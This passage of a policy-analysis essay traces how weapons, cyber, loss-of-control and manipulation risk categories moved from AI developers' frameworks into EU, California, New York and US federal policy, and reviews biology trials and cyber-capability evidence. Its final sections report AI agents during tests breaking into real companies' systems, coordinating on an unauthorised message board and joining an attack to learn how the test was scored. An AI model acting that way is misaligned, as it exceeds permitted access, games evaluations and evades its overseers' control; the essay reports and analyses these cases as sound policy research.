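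OpenAI's 2025 framework has a related exception. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided it says so publicly, stays more protective than the other company and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained in the same Fortune story that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose).

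Thresholds have also been harder to apply than developers expected. By February 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had added safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty made it hard to persuade others to act.

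All this affects how much the categories constrain a company much more than which categories it tests. A company may relax its rules on what it must do when a model reaches a biology threshold, and still run the biology tests before every major release.

### Who had the categories first?

Companies and their advisers wrote about weapons, cyberattacks and self-copying before the White House commitments of July 2023. All three appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4 system card in March and in the paper "Model evaluation for extreme risks" in May.

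The companies credited governments, though they were partly citing commitments that companies had helped to write. Anthropic said that emerging policy proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States had influenced its first policy, and that its existing safeguards overlapped substantially with the White House commitments. OpenAI described its framework as one way of meeting those commitments.

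The July commitments included testing for bias. Anthropic's policy left bias to other teams, and six weeks later the reporting duty in Biden's order omitted it too. There is no evidence that the White House copied Anthropic, and the order's legal basis gave officials their own reason to leave bias out. OpenAI then included persuasion, a danger not named in the order's definition. It would have had no reason to do so if it had simply been following the government.

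Some of the same people were also involved. Paul Christiano, who was already advising the British taskforce when Anthropic's policy took effect, had co-written the May 2023 paper. Anthropic consulted him and ARC Evals on its tests for self-copying, and said they were developing the kind of policy it had adopted. Yoshua Bengio, too, advised the taskforce and co-wrote the paper. RAND also had links to both sides. Its president was one of the trustees whom Anthropic had to consult before changing the policy, and Anthropic based its security measures partly on a forthcoming RAND report about protecting model weights. That report concerned theft, so it is not evidence that RAND chose Anthropic's categories.

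METR's influence on the format is easier to trace. OpenAI's 2023 framework credited other organisations for publishing "Responsible Scaling Policies" and linked to a post by ARC Evals (METR's former name) rather than to Anthropic's policy. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy also credited METR with introducing the idea.

Both governments and companies shaped the categories. Much of the vocabulary came from defence and export control, and security officials had taken an interest in AI-designed toxins before any company had a framework. But a fairly small group of developers, safety researchers and security specialists turned these concerns into abilities that someone could test a model for. Several members of this group worked with companies and governments at the same time.

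The movement of ideas from companies to governments is easier to see after 2023. Anthropic hoped from the start that its policy would encourage rivals to adopt similar ones and eventually inform legislation. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that the law require the largest developers to test for four categories of risk, the first two listed being biological weapons and offensive cyber operations.

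## How did the categories enter law and later US policy?

By the time Anthropic proposed its four categories to lawmakers in June 2026, California and New York had already passed laws with a similar list, and the European Union had published a detailed code. California's legislators acknowledged that they had drawn heavily on the companies' work. Their statute, *California SB 53* (2025, in the AGORA database of AI laws), includes a finding that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frontier frameworks as an industry best practice. The legislators wanted every large developer to publish a framework that met a common standard. They also cited the governor's report on frontier AI and testimony at their own hearings.

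### The four risks in the European code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the European market, either through a model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition doesn't list specific dangers, so companies needed to know which ones to look for.

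According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including developers, academics and civil society groups. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) specifies four systemic risks in its safety chapter: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. As CSET explains, developers must always assess these four and also look for others. The code's examples of where to look include discrimination, privacy, public mental health, child sexual abuse material and the environment. A signatory must consider such risks but can conclude that its model does not pose them at a systemic level.

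Bias is hard to classify as a systemic risk under the code, because a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much older software can discriminate against job applicants. The code also lists features that make a risk more likely to count as systemic. These include harm that spreads quickly, is hard to reverse or can be caused by only a few people, which describes a pandemic or a cyberattack better than years of unfair decisions. However, the list also includes risk that grows with the number of users, which favours counting bias.

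According to Samwald and colleagues, the choice of the four categories took "international approaches" into account, and they cite recital 110 of the AI Act. That recital, part of the Act's preamble, lists CBRN risks, offensive cyber capabilities, tool use, self-replication, bias and discrimination, disinformation and privacy. Its list is very close to the White House list of July 2023. The drafters therefore saw bias listed as a risk but left it out of the four.

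Some of the wording also resembles Biden's order. In both texts, the weapons risk is that AI lowers barriers to entry, and the cyber risk is that it automates vulnerability discovery. The European version is broader, covering accidents as well as attacks, and experienced attackers as well as novices. Yoshua Bengio, the adviser to the British taskforce, chaired one of the working groups.

For each systemic risk, the code requires a signatory to gather outside information, evaluate the model, work out how the harm could happen, estimate the risk and keep monitoring after release. The testers need access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, and under the code at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Independent evaluators must test the model too, unless it is similar to one that has already passed or the company cannot find anyone qualified. A company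 must always assess the risk from biological weapons, but it has to apply these standards to discrimination only if it decides that its model poses a systemic risk of discrimination.

### California's numerical definition

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

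- provide expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The figure of 50 was a political choice. An earlier version of the bill, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, required the disaster to kill or seriously injure more than 100 people.

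The single-incident requirement excludes harm that builds up across many separate cases. If a chatbot's bad medical advice contributed to 60 deaths in different towns over a year, the total would exceed the 50-death threshold, but the deaths would not arise from one incident, and bad medical advice is not one of the three kinds of conduct. A model that unfairly rejected a million loan applications would not qualify either, however much money the applicants lost.

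The cyber clause covers an attack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, whereas a model that helps someone make a weapon falls under the definition even if a person directs every step. If a criminal gang used a model to write the code for an attack on a hospital network and then ran the attack itself, the cyber clause would probably not apply. This is odd, because the legislature named "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as a concern in its own findings, and developers test extensively whether their models can help human hackers.

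SB 53 specifies what to compare a model with, which Biden's order had left open. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in much the same form without a foundation model, so a chatbot that repeats a textbook creates no catastrophic risk in the legal sense. The definition is less clear about a chatbot that gathers facts from 40 papers and explains how they fit together, which is what biosecurity specialists worried about in 2023. If a developer argued that every fact was public, a prosecutor could answer that the combination was not.

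The law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write and publish a framework describing how they set capability thresholds and check models against them, but it does not prescribe any test. Developers must follow their framework and, when they release a model, publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. A company that skips a biology test it promised in its framework breaks the law, but officials have much less to enforce if the framework is vague. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company required to have a framework.

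Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", but the term is narrowly defined. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, which looks like a cyberattack without human oversight. Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or a billion dollars in damage, so the incident would probably qualify only if the models had also deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

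### New York's retreat to the California text

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments removed the ban on deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and the requirement that developers hire an outside auditor every year.

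The final definition of catastrophic risk in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is the same as California's, including its odd treatment of cyberattacks. New York also copied California's finding about companies' voluntary frameworks. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), negotiators replaced much of the text with California's but kept several of the original provisions. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write further rules. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

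| | EU code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Enabling CBRN "attacks or accidents" | "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon |
| Cyberattacks | "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" | A cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| Loss of control | Humans no longer able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" |
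| Manipulation | "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" | Not named |
| Other crimes by a model acting alone | Not named | Murder, assault, extortion and theft |
| Bias and privacy | Examples of risks to consider | Not named |
| Minimum harm | No number | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion |
| Main duty | Test, assess and reduce the risk | Publish a framework, follow it and report results |

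The two state laws are weak evidence that legislators independently agreed on the worst dangers, since one is largely a copy of the other. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* points out that most state AI laws deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception, and that RAISE is unusual in concentrating on catastrophes. American legislators have therefore addressed social harms, but mostly in separate laws that do not work through developers' frontier frameworks.

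### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The federal government had no comparable law. On 23 July 2025, six months after revoking Biden's order, President Trump released *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, a strategy mostly about building more AI faster. Wiley's *White House Launches AI Action Plan and Executive Orders* (2025) lists the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

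The plan reversed Biden's approach to bias. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) reports that frontier models bought by the government would have to reflect "objective truth" and not "top-down ideological bias". A companion order was titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The plan also recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk.

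The plan reversed little of the earlier policy on weapons and cyberattacks. It recommended that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. It also called for stronger screening of synthetic DNA orders, continuing a programme from Biden's executive order.

### Executive Order 14409

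Cyberattacks then became the leading concern. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had advanced hacking abilities. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) traces Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, to that announcement.

The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with cyber threats throughout. It does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and it does not mention discrimination. Its central provision works as follows:

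1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed the threshold and so become "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building will qualify.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
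4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft, which Trump refused to sign in May, had a 90-day window.

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead this work, and NIST has only a consulting role. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) emphasises that the head of an intelligence agency, not a civilian body, makes the final decision. Under Biden, the AI Safety Institute had shared the cyber tests with the NSA. Breaking Defense (2026) adds that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking but can decline to hand over a model early. The agency could presumably test any model once it was on sale.

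The order gives no reason for leaving out biology. One possible reason is that its method, early access to models, is especially suited to defending against cyberattacks. A power company can use 30 days with a strong model to find and repair flaws in its own software, and the order sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate such repairs. Thirty days with a model that understands viruses would not protect a population from a new virus. Officials may also have seen no need for a second programme because the institute was already testing for biological risk.

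In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security. That description fits the vocabulary and the choice of agencies well, but it fits the tests less well because section 4 of Biden's order had already concentrated on weapons and hacking. The service also says the voluntary design could fail if a major developer refuses to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the danger.

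The benchmark is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether it measures the right skills or what the threshold is. The companies' published system cards have gaps, but they do include scores.

### The export-control order against Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the department told the company to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version of the same model, for all foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States". Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the suspension covered its own foreign employees and that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying, and they returned on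 1 July.

The legal basis was export control. American rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even if the technology never leaves the country. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, this rule fits chatbots poorly. One difficulty is that a model's future answers do not exist yet, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access to controlled technology is not a release. Officials could instead have put the models on a list of controlled items, but the entry for model weights was part of a Biden rule that Trump's officials rescinded in May 2025.

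The government also acted before its new classified benchmark was due. The deadline was 1 August, seven weeks after the letter. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system", but agreed with Anthropic that a government should be able to block unsafe releases.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company said it did not want this to become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Twelve days later, officials approved a general release.

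### Is this a licensing system?

Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409 rules out reading the order as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights read this clause as ruling out an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Just Security argued that a president could not create such a regulator by order in any case, because that would take a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt.

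The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government built what is in practice a licensing system, in which officials decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it first and when everyone else may have it. It argues that the treatment of Anthropic made the voluntary programme compulsory for the rest of the industry, because every developer now knew what could happen to it. Writers on the right reached a similar conclusion. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Dean Ball wrote that he had called the order an involuntary preapproval regime when Trump signed it, and that the two June episodes had proved him right.

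The description fits what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI that summer. But an ordinary licensing system has published criteria, an application and some way to appeal, and developers had none of these. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and did not publish it. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, announced a lawsuit by the campaign group Protect Democracy to obtain information about it. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not say which models it covered or whether developers could share them with other governments. (Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so these are not two separate critics.)

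It is unclear from this episode how much officials feared the model itself. The Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February, and was trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress suspects the administration's motives but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. National security law let officials act without publishing their evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether they sincerely feared hacking or used it as a pretext.

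### What the comparison between governments says about motive

The weapons and cyber tests continued under Trump, even though he and Biden disagreed about bias and regulation. Biden wanted agencies to prevent discrimination by AI, while Trump's officials objected to what they saw as left-wing bias in the models. Trump also revoked Biden's order requiring companies to report their tests. The focus on weapons and cyberattacks survived after the advisers and donors around Biden's White House lost their influence there, so that influence is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

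The categories could have survived the change of president because the danger was real or because officials were following institutional habit, so their survival does not show that evidence was the cause. Both presidents were responsible for national security and relied on many of the same agencies, which already had tests and specialists in these subjects. Weapons and cyberattacks were also among the few AI risks that an administration opposed to regulation could address without seeming to contradict itself.

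The order of June 2026 is more informative because it covered only cyberattacks, rather than the usual pair of weapons and cyberattacks. In 2023 officials had little evidence that models could hack and acted on a forecast, whereas the 2026 order followed a model's demonstrated abilities. Even here, protection was not the only motive. Three days later Trump issued a memorandum that, according to the Congressional Research Service, told security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The NSA, which measures models' hacking skills, also has its own uses for them because it breaks into foreign networks as part of its job.

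The EU's AI Act regulates a market, and the European Commission is not a security agency, but the Commission still kept weapons and cyberattacks as categories. This shows that a government body does not need a security mission to adopt them. However, the code's drafters had studied international approaches, borrowed some of their language and consulted AI developers, so Europe did not arrive at the same categories as the US and UK entirely independently.

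Europe's different mandate led to a different list of risks, most clearly in its inclusion of manipulation. Samwald and colleagues connect manipulation to democratic processes and fundamental rights, both of which the AI Act is meant to protect. They were not simply copying the industry, since OpenAI had just dropped persuasion and few other companies covered it. OpenAI has since adjusted to the European list, and its separate framework for regulators now covers exactly the same four risks.

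The European list of four still leaves out discrimination, probably because the AI Act deals with it mainly through rules on particular uses, such as software that selects job applicants. A security agency might leave discrimination out because it falls outside the agency's job, but that cannot be the reason here, since the Act's definition of systemic risk names fundamental rights.

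## Has later evidence borne out the choice?

In 2023 officials and companies prioritised weapons and cyberattacks largely because of forecasts, and enough time has passed to check some of them. The evidence then was stronger for biological risks than for cyberattacks, but in most of the careful experiments researchers have since run on biology, chatbots helped people much less than the warnings implied. The evidence on cyberattacks was thin in 2023 and is now strong.

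### Two trials in early 2024

Critics of the first biology studies had wanted a comparison with a search engine, and two such comparisons appeared in January 2024. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise in which 12 teams of three researchers played attackers. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan for a biological attack in one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot.

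Eight specialists scored the plans from 1 to 9, four judging the biology and four the operation. RAND multiplied the two scores and took the square root, so a plan with a 9 for its operation and a 1 for its biology would get 3 overall instead of the ordinary average of 5. This makes sense because an attack needs both parts to work.

The teams with chatbots averaged 3.30 and the teams without them 3.52. If chatbots made no difference, random variation would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough for a real attacker to carry out. One of the two chatbots refused many detailed questions, so the exercise partly measured its safeguards.

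The exercise could also have missed a real effect. The difference of 0.22 points was about half its standard error, so the standard error was about 0.45. With only 12 teams, that gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. Individual teams could differ by more than that. RAND added three teams with unusual backgrounds, and two of them, given the same scenario and chatbot, scored 1.25 and 5.24. RAND attributed the higher score mainly to diligent reading of academic papers.

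The final report also gave less support to a preliminary finding that Rocco Casagrande had described in December 2023, that chatbots significantly improved the operational side of the plans. Teams with one chatbot scored higher on operations in three scenarios and the same in the fourth, but teams with the other had mixed results.

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) quotes RAND's researchers as concluding that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. A study of twelve teams is too small to support a claim that strong. The researchers are more careful in the report itself, where they say they did not measure how far the models of summer 2023 fell short of being useful.

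OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a second, larger trial, in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked alone on five research tasks covering the stages of a biological attack. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the biologists' version did not refuse dangerous questions. Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, wrote the tasks and marked the answers, and he co-authored the study.

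Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score, on a 10-point scale, by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Completeness scores rose by 0.82 for the biologists and 0.41 for the students. GPT-4 did not save either group time, although OpenAI's testers had thought a year earlier that it shortened this kind of research by hours.

OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant after it corrected for the number of comparisons. A researcher who makes 20 comparisons at the usual 5% level should expect about one false alarm, so OpenAI used a standard correction that divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. It noted in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. OpenAI also pointed out that such corrections guard against false alarms, whereas in a safety test missing a real danger may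 be much worse. The results look like weak evidence of a small benefit, mainly to people who were already experts.

OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous information was available online without AI. Yet biological attacks are rare, with one terrorism database recording 36 in about 50 years, roughly 0.02% of its 209,706 attacks, according to Mouton and colleagues. Together, these findings suggest that something other than a lack of information was holding most attackers back.

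### Stronger safeguards in 2025

The models kept improving, and the next important change was in how companies handled unclear test results. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the "level 3" safeguards that its policy required for models able to help substantially with CBRN weapons, though it said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor on the most important tests, and Anthropic wrote in its fuller report that it "could not rule out the need" for the stronger standard.

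Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the decision in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Anthropic worried that the model might help a novice terrorist make a much more destructive weapon than he otherwise could. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," he said, but the company thought it was close enough to justify caution.

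Anthropic's safeguards included separate programs that monitored conversations and blocked a narrow range of weapons-related material. The company also put more than 100 security controls around the model's weights. These included limits on how fast data could leave its systems, which would make a file as large as the weights slow to steal.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks, as "High" for biology and chemistry. It acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

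Both companies added these safeguards because no test could show that the models were safe, not because tests had shown them to be dangerous. Previously, they had waited for a test to show danger. The new policy may well be right for pandemic risks. But a company following it will also add safeguards when its tests have become too easy, so the safeguards on Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent are weak evidence of whether the warnings of 2023 were correct.

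### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A month after Anthropic's decision, researchers began the largest public test of whether chatbots help novices with real laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to have access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous content switched off, and the other 76 to have only the internet.

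The participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), which is not a significant difference.

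Some of the secondary results favoured the chatbots. In the group with chatbots, 68.8% of people succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The gap was wider, and significant, among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The chatbot group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to a chatbot made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the uncertainty interval was wide, from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

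The trial had trouble detecting moderate effects because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it does little to show that they made no difference.

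Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with chatbots came to think they were less helpful, while participants without them became more convinced that they would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Participants who used the chatbots more were no more successful at growing cells.

### Why high test scores and the laboratory result can both be true

Models do extremely well on computer-based biology tasks. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents three tasks that combine biology and programming, and every agent they tested beat the median human expert on all three. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), cites another study in which novices with models were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. These results contrast with those from the laboratory, where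 the same technology made little difference.

Part of the answer is that experts write the test questions, in precise technical language, as Hong and colleagues note. A novice may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. The models in the trial often gave wrong answers on the DNA task, recommending incorrect sequences and materials. People with chatbots requested their first materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

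Laboratory work also has many steps, and a failure at any of them can ruin the result. Suppose a chatbot raises a novice's chance of completing each of three steps from 40% to 50%, and the steps are independent. The chance of completing all three rises from:

0.4³ = 6.4% to 0.5³ = 12.5%

These numbers are made up, though the first is close to the 6.6% that Hong and colleagues found in the internet group. The novice's chance of finishing has nearly doubled, but seven out of eight novices still fail. The odds of success have risen by a factor of about 2.1, and a trial of 153 people would fail to detect an effect of that size more often than not.

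The models have also changed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations with the chatbots. In the reanalysis, models from mid-2025 frequently gave incorrect advice, and models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The trial's result therefore partly reflects mistakes that newer models make less often. Novices may still be unable to follow better advice, and only another laboratory trial could measure how much it helps them.

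This matters for a long-running argument about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually gain by doing laboratory work. In 2023 Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that AI could not replace it. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) replies that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published by RAND, argues that safety assessments have relied too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb.

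The case of one bomb-maker does not show that novices could make a virus, which takes different skills. But the laboratory trial gives this side some support, because more than half of the novices without chatbots managed to grow cells, a task that was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. If people can learn such skills from videos, the barrier to biological weapons is lower than many experts assumed, but chatbots have also done less to lower it.

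Robots could make hands-on skill even less important. As a physical check on their tests, Liu and colleagues had an OpenAI model write instructions for a laboratory robot, and in three experiments the robot assembled DNA with the expected sequences. Hong and colleagues warn that their trial does not estimate the effect of connecting models to tools that automate laboratory work.

### Biology in late 2026

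By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was making firmer judgements. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated the model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, which covers help with known ones. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows these documents closely, agreed about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that the tests would warn of a sudden jump in ability in advance.

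These judgements still rest on proxies such as test scores and written plans. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) addresses the gap between such measurements and an estimate of real-world risk.

A small trial in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* illustrates the difficulty. Novices wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and experts checked them for 14 elements that a workable plan would need. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3, an existing model, rather than with the internet alone, because it wanted to know how much risk Beam's release would add. That is a sensible question for a company deciding whether to publish a model, but if each developer compares its model with the last one, a series of small increases could add up to a large one without any single release looking dangerous.

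The closest thing to evidence from actual use appeared in September 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) puts the number of cases at five. The concern is therefore no longer purely theoretical, although work that could support a weapon may have an innocent purpose. The people involved were also scientists, while most of the thresholds and trials concern novices, who know much less and would need much more help.

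### From GPT-4 to Mythos

In early 2023, OpenAI's outside experts found GPT-4 no better than existing tools at several basic hacking tasks. Dario Amodei told the Senate only that he suspected AI might be misused for cyberattacks, as it might be in biology.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model, working without human help, had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first.

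Some people suspected that Mythos' cyber capabilities had been exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated two skills that the announcement had mentioned together: finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack.

The evidence on the second skill was clear. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into an index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of it. The gap between the two models had been hard to see on older tests because both scored close to the maximum.

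It was harder to tell whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Among 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the organisations were also searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantage here was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

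The British government's testers reached a similar view of the model's overall strength. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called it a step up from earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many stages. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview succeeded in one of these simulations in three out of ten attempts, while every other model had failed each time. The journalist Tom Quinn emphasised that the institute could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

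Later models have weakened that reservation. By September, OpenAI's Astra had built a working attack on a widely used browser, and OpenAI had rated the model "Critical" for cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) explains that both companies were by then preparing to sell shares to the public, and needed to convince investors that their businesses were growing while assuring governments that their models were safe. A frightening announcement can be good publicity for a powerful product. But OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, which limited what it could sell, and outside testers had confirmed much of the improvement in Anthropic's model.

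Evidence also comes from real attacks. The blogger foxphilip points out in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the International AI Safety Report treated AI-assisted cyberattacks as largely hypothetical in 2025. The 2026 edition described real incidents, including attacks by state-level groups in which AI did part of the work by itself.

### Break-ins during tests

METR investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

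Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four similar cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In each case, the company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted signs that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their own models had also entered companies' systems during tests.

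These break-ins are better evidence of ability than any test score, because the targets were real and their owners had not agreed to take part or weakened their defences for a test. They settle any doubt from 2023 that a language model could attack a working company.

But the 2023 policies mostly addressed people using models to carry out attacks, and in these cases nobody had asked the models to attack the companies they broke into. The break-ins are therefore at least as strong a reason to test for loss of control as to test for cyberattacks. Several of the early lists also included loss of control, though usually lower down and with much less funding.

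### Weaknesses in cryptography

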